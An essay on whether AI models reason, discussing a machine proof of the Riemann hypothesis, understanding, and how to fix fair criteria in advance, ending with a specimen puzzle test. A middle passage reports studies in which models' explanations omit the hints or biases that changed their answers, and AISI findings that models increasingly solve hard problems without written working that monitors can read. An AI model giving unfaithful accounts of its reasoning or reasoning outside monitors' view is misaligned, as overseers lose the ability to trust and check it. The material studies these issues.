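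*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) tests for copying in a different way. It had language models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what Euclid's system makes available, and compared which earlier results each proof relied on. The models' proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones. This pattern held across different models, and the models' proofs were more likely to diverge from the human ones on propositions with more complex proofs. The *Elements* is among the most reprinted books in the world, so a model that only recited it should have matched Euclid closely. The models may still have drawn on later textbooks that prove the same propositions differently, which would also make their proofs resemble one another.

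None of this affects the view, held by Boghossian among others, that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. Someone who holds that view would have denied that the machine reasoned even if the proof had been one page long.

### Whether it understood

Understanding a proof takes more than following it. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². We can prove this by checking that the rule holds for *n* = 1, then showing that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². A reader can check this proof and still feel that the result is a coincidence. We can also start with a single square tile and add L-shaped layers along two sides of the square, first with 3 tiles, then with 5, and so on. Each layer uses the next odd number of tiles and completes a larger square, so the reader can see why the rule holds.

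A student who can produce only the first proof has still reasoned. Kempt and Lavie hold that reasoning does not always require understanding, and mathematicians seem to agree in practice, since they often say they proved something before they understood it. So even if Claude did not understand the Riemann proof, it may still have reasoned.

People usually show that they understand an argument by simplifying it, explaining it, and seeing what else it proves. According to McBurnett, much of this happened within ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly a 58th of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, had three AI systems write a 265-page exposition. The company Axiom extended the method to further families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct.

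People directed all this work, so it isn't clear how much of the understanding was the machines'. Their understanding also seems limited. Tao found that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the interesting ones, which a writer who knew what mattered would presumably avoid. He also calls the systems opaque about how they solve problems. The systems' own explanations can't settle the matter because they can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition when it had used another.

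*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes the "motivated explanation" as a standard for giving mathematicians credit, and it could help here too. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, admits that a cynic could see the proposal as self-serving. A motivated explanation introduces a new idea only after showing the problem that calls for it, and may begin with a natural mistake and correct it. A reader can ask of each idea whether it is clear where it came from. If a machine regularly produced such explanations for its own new theorems, without direction, that would be good evidence of understanding in every sense except those that require consciousness or something else that behaviour can't reveal.

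### Whether people learned anything

Whether anyone understands a proof is a question about people, and the answer can change while the machine stays the same. If mathematicians fully understand the Riemann proof in 2030, that will not change how well Claude reasoned in 2026. A critic who says that nobody understands the proof has therefore not addressed whether the machine reasoned.

People learned at once that the hypothesis is true, so the many theorems mathematicians had proved by assuming it now hold outright. But they did not at first learn why it is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs, told a reporter that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expected mathematicians to be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thought would probably take years.

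Readable accounts came much sooner than that. Jimmie Adriazola, at Arizona State University, directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps still taken on trust. A machine's writing an account in a week doesn't mean that people understand the proof yet, and Aaronson may turn out to be right that this will take years. But by the end of November, the claim that the proof had taught people nothing was already too strong.

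The 940-page manuscript that the ninety volunteers formalised was Alessandro Masullo's rival attempt to prove the same hypothesis, written without AI. The volunteers found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The manuscript therefore proved nothing, though mathematicians could read and discuss it more easily than the machine's proof, which was correct but unreadable at first.

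András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks it doesn't matter who makes a discovery, as long as people end up knowing and understanding more. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits that he and his colleagues fear for their jobs, and he thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the aims of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

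## Criteria for reasoning that can be fixed in advance

Tao had good reasons for his list of goals, but he published it just as machines were starting to solve open problems, so it looked like a retreat. People can avoid that suspicion by choosing a criterion for reasoning before they know which machines will meet it. Researchers have proposed several criteria that could help, although each gives a strange result in at least one simple case.

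### What makes a criterion fair

"Reasoning" has several established meanings, so no experiment can find the one correct criterion. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with "probability". He argued that an exact replacement for a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four tests to definitions of intelligence. The new concept should resemble the old one, have exact rules of use, lead to general laws, and be simple. The resemblance needn't be close, which is why zoologists could drop whales from "fish". But we would reject a definition of intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, however exact, because it doesn't resemble the everyday concept.

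Someone could choose a criterion because they know who will fail it, even if it passes all four tests. With dozens of benchmarks available, a critic can nearly always find one that a new model fails, and its developer can find one that it passes. To prevent this kind of selection, people should write the criterion down before the results are in. If a success then reveals a flaw in the test, as it did with Winograd schemas, they can adopt a better one, but they should still report the verdict under the original criterion and present the better test as new.

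The criterion should also say which results would count for or against a machine. Otherwise, either side can interpret it to suit whatever happens. Some respectable definitions, including Boghossian's definition of inference, can't do this. Anyone may adopt such a definition, but they can't then cite a machine's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't reason, since its successes would not have counted as evidence either.

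People, animals and machines should have to meet the same standard. Otherwise a critic can fault a model for applying a memorised formula and praise a student for doing the same. It's less clear how to treat them equally, because an ape can't take a written exam, and Chollet argued that playing chess well is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine. The tests may differ, but they have to measure the same ability and provide equally strong evidence of it. Adapting a test can make it easier or harder, so the written criterion should also specify the adaptations.

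The criterion should allow degrees, because a yes or no would leave out most of what we know about a model that reliably solves four-step problems but only half of twelve-step ones. Some decisions need a yes or no, such as whether OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence under its contract with Microsoft. People can set a pass mark for those decisions without claiming that a system just below it can't reason at all.

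Most adults fail Wason's card task, so a criterion that tolerated no errors would exclude most adults. Tolerating errors without a limit could excuse any failure, so researchers can measure how often people err on the same tasks and allow machines the same rate. They should still list separately any mistakes that people never make, because a machine that errs as often as people do could be wrong in ways nobody expects.

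### Competence, performance and animals

To tolerate errors without excusing everything, researchers have to distinguish failures of performance from a lack of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the false-belief test, in which the subject must predict that someone will look for an object where they left it, even though it is no longer there. A model that has only learned to predict text may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still show that it can tell which ending is right by giving it a higher probability than the others. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, because people often get instructions and practice questions while models get neither.

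The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf consider overlooking such obstacles one form of anthropocentric bias. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), they call another form mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike ours. They say it can add, because competence depends on whether the method is robust and general. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a similar real case, since it estimates a sum and works out the last digit separately. By their standard, it doesn't matter that this method is strange, and researchers should find out how widely it works.

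Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies it to grammar tests, where critics may expect near-perfect scores from a network while ignoring people's mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues risked a similar mistake by comparing their models with an imaginary grade-school student.

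Psychologists who study animals have argued for more than a century about crediting them with too much reasoning or too little. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony discover this by accident and slowly improve, but a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches.

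Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, is a well-known warning against crediting others with reasoning too readily. Melanie Mitchell tells the story in her published lecture *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 1904 an official study concluded that Hans's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

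The primatologist Frans de Waal worried about the opposite error, anthropodenial, his name for blindness to humanlike traits in other animals. In one of his examples, early experimenters thought gibbons were unintelligent because they wouldn't pull in strings to get food. The strings lay flat on the floor, and gibbons' long, hooked hands, which are good for swinging from branches, are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height in 1967, the gibbons pulled them in.

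Morgan's canon is hard to apply to a language model because it isn't obvious which explanation is the lower one. A model that gets far more sums right than it has room to store must be using some method to work them out. Although working out an answer seems to be a higher process than recalling it, here it is the simpler explanation.

Pfungst and Beck relied on experiments more than on a general rule. Pfungst took away a cue and the horse failed, while Beck took away an obstacle and the gibbons succeeded. A critic of a language model should likewise remove the suspected cue, and a defender the suspected obstacle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that people can invent performance limits just to rescue a theory, and that researchers seldom supply independent evidence for such limits, even in studies of humans. Yang and Wang supplied such evidence for Claude Opus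 5, which was much better at spotting impossible steel beams when they asked a narrower question.

However, the distinction between competence and performance doesn't settle which competence counts as reasoning. A pocket calculator has a robust and general method for arithmetic, but few people would say this means it reasons.

### Judging the steps

One answer, given by Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, is that reasoning is a process of search. They borrow the idea from John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to search for others that connect them. At each step of the search, the system chooses what to do next based on what it has found so far, and it stops when it reaches its goal. The route and the number of steps aren't fixed beforehand.

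They contrast this with memorisation and with "comprehension", their term for answering by association. A model can pick "populated areas" without searching for anything when asked where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. Different solvers may also use different processes to answer the same question. A solver who has done three problems of a type may still need to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 may need only something like muscle memory for the next one.

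Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to report whether a model's written steps are valid, meaning correct in themselves and consistent with one another. Suppose a model writes two ten-step solutions and gets one step wrong. The average share of valid steps is 95%, but only 50% of the solutions are valid throughout. The second figure falls quickly as solutions get longer. If each step has a 99% chance of being valid, independently of the others, a 100-step solution will be valid throughout only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A criterion that allows for ordinary slips should therefore use both figures or let solvers correct their mistakes.

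A model's written steps may be valid without having affected its answer. Steps are called faithful if the model relied on them, and researchers can test this by changing one. If a model working out 17 times 24 has written that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, they can replace 340 with 350 and let it continue. If the model uses the written steps, it should now answer 418 instead of 408. A careful reasoner might notice the error and still answer 408, so the test has to count a correction the model states separately from a failure to use the steps.

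In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons for it. The researchers also tested other kinds of bias, and only one of the 426 explanations they read for biased answers mentioned the bias.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in a similar way in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the explanation omitted the hint and so gave a wrong or incomplete account of why the model answered as it did.

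People don't do much better at reporting what influenced them. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. If leaving out a cause meant that a system wasn't reasoning, these shoppers weren't reasoning either. Nwadike and colleagues also cite an argument that the hint experiments measure how complete an explanation is, but that a step can influence the answer even if the text omits some other cause.

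The experiments give reason not to trust what a model writes about itself, which is a separate question from whether it can reason. That trust is important for safety because people often use one AI system to monitor another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the monitor reads the other system's actions and the text it uses to plan them.

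Its researchers have found that this text is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team expected. In their tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. These figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The trend will probably continue, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps.

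Reasoning does not have to be visible. If it did, a model would stop reasoning as soon as it no longer needed to write things down, which is absurd. Nwadike and colleagues point out that when Stephen Hawking lost his speech, he could still reason, although other people lost access to his reasoning. They recommend written steps because those steps are the evidence that outsiders can get.

The AISI result is still hard to explain with their theory. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text, so a single pass can't carry out a search of unlimited length. Nwadike and colleagues infer that models need written steps for reasoning in their sense. But a problem that takes a gifted student 40 minutes seems hard to solve by association. Perhaps a model can do a lot of searching in a few passes, or perhaps some of what they call comprehension should count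 as reasoning.

The definition also includes some very simple machines. A calculator that breaks numbers into prime factors might try dividing 91 by 2, 3 and 5 before finding that 7 works, and then stop because the result, 13, is prime. Its next step and when it stops depend on what it has found, so it is searching. We could accept that it reasons about factors, but most people would probably want to add the requirement that a reasoner can cope with problems its designers hadn't planned for.

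When a machine's working is hidden, researchers can choose tasks in which the answer contains its own justification, such as a proof or a list of moves that a program can check. Checking the answer doesn't establish whether its steps reflect how the machine reached it.

### Comparing machines with real people

Whether 37% is a good score for long solutions depends on how people would do, which benchmark designers often haven't measured. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of common sense and social judgement. On average, the participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. In a task about recognising supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing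 her art" as "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

A model that answered as most people do would have lost marks for that remark, and a critic could have reported the result as a failure of social reasoning. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's answers before judging a model by them. Most benchmarks keep only the majority answer, but they would keep the full distribution of answers and how sure each person was. They also want designers to start from a theory of the ability they are testing. Psychologists have used 220 tasks and measures to study how children understand other minds, but AI researchers often rely on the false-belief test alone.

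These recommendations are for benchmarks of *human-like* intelligence, which makes judgements and mistakes similar to ours. Ying and colleagues distinguish it from *human-level* intelligence, which does as well as people by any method, and they say their advice may not suit tests of theorem proving. Matching people's answers would be a poor general criterion for reasoning, because a table that stored those answers in the right proportions would meet it perfectly and an expert who saw what everyone else had missed would do badly. Human results are more useful in tests of reasoning for checking the official answers and deciding how many errors to tolerate.

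Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow more from the study of babies and animals. Under her six principles, researchers would watch for their own habit of seeing human traits in machines, run control experiments, vary the questions, find out how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study errors. She complains that researchers keep producing harder benchmarks when they need better methods, and her principles would not necessarily make tests harder. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she still thought in August 2026 that researchers lacked adequate ways to measure machine cognition.

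She gives an example of how psychologists treat human subjects. In 2007 researchers reported that babies who had watched a puppet climb a hill preferred the character that helped it to the one that pushed it down. Five years later another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helpful scenes. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the babies preferred the character that pushed the climber down. The original team replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Critics of machines are being fair if they do what the second group did, which was to notice another explanation and test it.

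Mitchell and her colleagues also asked people and models to solve simple grid puzzles like those in ARC and to state the rule behind each one. When they got the grid right, people stated the rule the designer had in mind about 90% of the time, while o3 and two other reasoning models did so about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in an unintended way, for instance by using the numbers that stood for colours.

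The comparison with people makes this result much more informative, because people weren't perfect either. But the two kinds of unintended answer shouldn't count equally against a model. A wrong rule that happens to produce the right grid is a sign of luck or a shortcut. A rule that fits every example is a reasonable inference, even if no person would have thought of it, and marking it down comes close to mechanistic chauvinism. It is still useful to know when a model uses such a rule, because a model that relies on the numbers will go wrong when someone changes them.

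### A profile of abilities

People might argue less about whether a machine reasons if they didn't have to give a single verdict. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a profile of ten abilities, taken from a psychological theory based on a century of human test results. One is on-the-spot reasoning, which includes deduction, induction and planning. Others include mathematics, general knowledge, working memory, vision and the ability to store new long-term memories. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100, which represents the level of a well-educated adult.

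GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. On reasoning, GPT-4 got 0 of the 10 points and GPT-5 got 7, while both got 0 for storing new memories. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, is among the definition's many contributors, so he has publicly backed a standard by which later models can be judged.

The profile separates abilities that a single word groups together. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still did well on intelligence tests. Nobody would say that he couldn't reason. A profile treats a model with the same gap the same way, as it should. The total is less helpful, because a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90, and readers couldn't tell from that number which ability was missing.

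The theory groups abilities by how human scores rise and fall together. Ying and colleagues warn that machines' abilities may not group in the same way, and Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark scores with office work suggests that they don't. Even with the profile, somebody still has to decide how to test on-the-spot reasoning and whether to count a high score that comes from practice.

The table applies the four proposals to some simple cases. The expert is the one who sees the solution of an equation at once.

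| Basis for judging | Calculator | Lookup table | Expert's intuition | Current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes, but only for arithmetic | No, because it has no general method | Yes, if she can also solve harder equations | Yes on many tasks, though it may not always show |
| Process | Only if it searches, as in factoring | No | No, because she took no steps | Yes when it writes valid steps; otherwise hard to tell |
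| Likeness to people | No, because it makes too few mistakes | Yes, if it stores people's answers | Only if others answer as she does | In part |
| Profile | Some credit for mathematics | High marks wherever it has stored the answers | Credit for a correct answer | High marks in mathematics, uneven elsewhere |

A lookup table can pass a test that judges only answers, as Block argued with his imaginary conversation machine. Requiring solvers to show their steps can exclude an expert who answers without them. A good criterion should exclude the table but not the expert, so it needs problems that nobody could have stored in advance and answers that a program can check without knowing how the solver found them.

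### A specimen criterion

The example below uses "reasoning" in one sense, to mean solving unfamiliar problems in several steps. The organisers would publish it, with a date, before testing anything. They would also ask at least one sceptic and one enthusiast to sign it and write down the result they expect.

A practice puzzle gives the solver a row of coloured counters and rules for replacing neighbouring pairs. Red-blue may become green, green-red may become blue, and blue-red may become red. The task is to turn red-blue-red into a single blue counter. Replacing the first two counters gives green-red, which can then become blue. Replacing the last two gives red-red, which no rule covers, so a solver who starts there has to go back.

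Puzzles of this sort are well known, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains a famous one. The test would therefore use ten other kinds, which the designers would keep secret until the developer had stopped changing the model. It would include 20 puzzles of each kind. A quarter of the 200 would have no solution, and the right response would be to say so. The rest would take four to 16 moves.

The comparison group would be 200 adults with no training in logic or programming, each attempting 20 of the puzzles and paid according to their results. They and the model would get the same instructions and practice. The people could use paper and the model could write at any length, but neither could run a program. To allow for slips, the organisers would point out one illegal move per puzzle and let the solver continue from the position before it.

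Suppose the adults solve 60% of the puzzles on average. A model of exactly the same ability would usually score within about seven points of that, because the margin for chance on 200 puzzles is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

Success on one puzzle makes success on others of the same kind more likely, so luck affects the total score more, and the organisers would widen the margin to ten points to allow for this. The model would pass at 70% or above and fail below 50%, and a score in between would leave the question open. If the adults averaged less than 40% or more than 85%, the test would be void, because puzzles that hard or that easy would not show the differences between solvers. A solver that called every puzzle impossible would score only 25%.

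The process check would use 100 further puzzles. Halfway through each, the organisers would change one position in the solver's notes to another from which the puzzle can still be finished. If the model had written no notes, they would give it a half-finished solution with an altered position. The solver would pass by continuing correctly from the new position or by pointing out the change, and would fail by making moves that fit only the old one. People would take the same check, and the model would have to come within ten points of their score.

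| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model passes both parts | It solves unfamiliar problems in several steps at least as well as an average adult, and it uses the written steps |
| It solves the puzzles but fails the process check | It has the ability, but people shouldn't rely on its notes to learn how it got an answer |
| It fails overall but matches people on short puzzles | It has the ability to a lesser degree, or slips more often in long solutions |
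| It fails even on short puzzles, although it can solve the practice kind | Its skill probably depends on familiar kinds of puzzle |
| Its score falls between 50% and 70% | Too little to decide, so the organisers should run a larger test |

No result would show whether the model takes its premises to support its conclusions. Someone who thinks reasoning requires this could still sign if they said beforehand that a pass wouldn't change their mind. The test also excludes animals, because it relies on written instructions. To test apes, the organisers would have to design a version with real objects and state in advance how much training to allow.

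A calculator couldn't take the test, and a lookup table would fail because nobody could have filled it with the answers. The expert's quick solutions would count as long as her moves were legal. A current model such as GPT-6 Astra, which learned the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3, would probably pass. Its passing would be no reason to raise the threshold, which depends on what ordinary adults can do.

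Developers could spoil the test by training a model on so many invented puzzles that hardly any kind was new to it. The organisers could ask developers to disclose such training, and could then leave out any kind of puzzle that closely matches it. The organisers would need to define a close match before the test, because that definition is the easiest part of the criterion to adjust once the scores are known.
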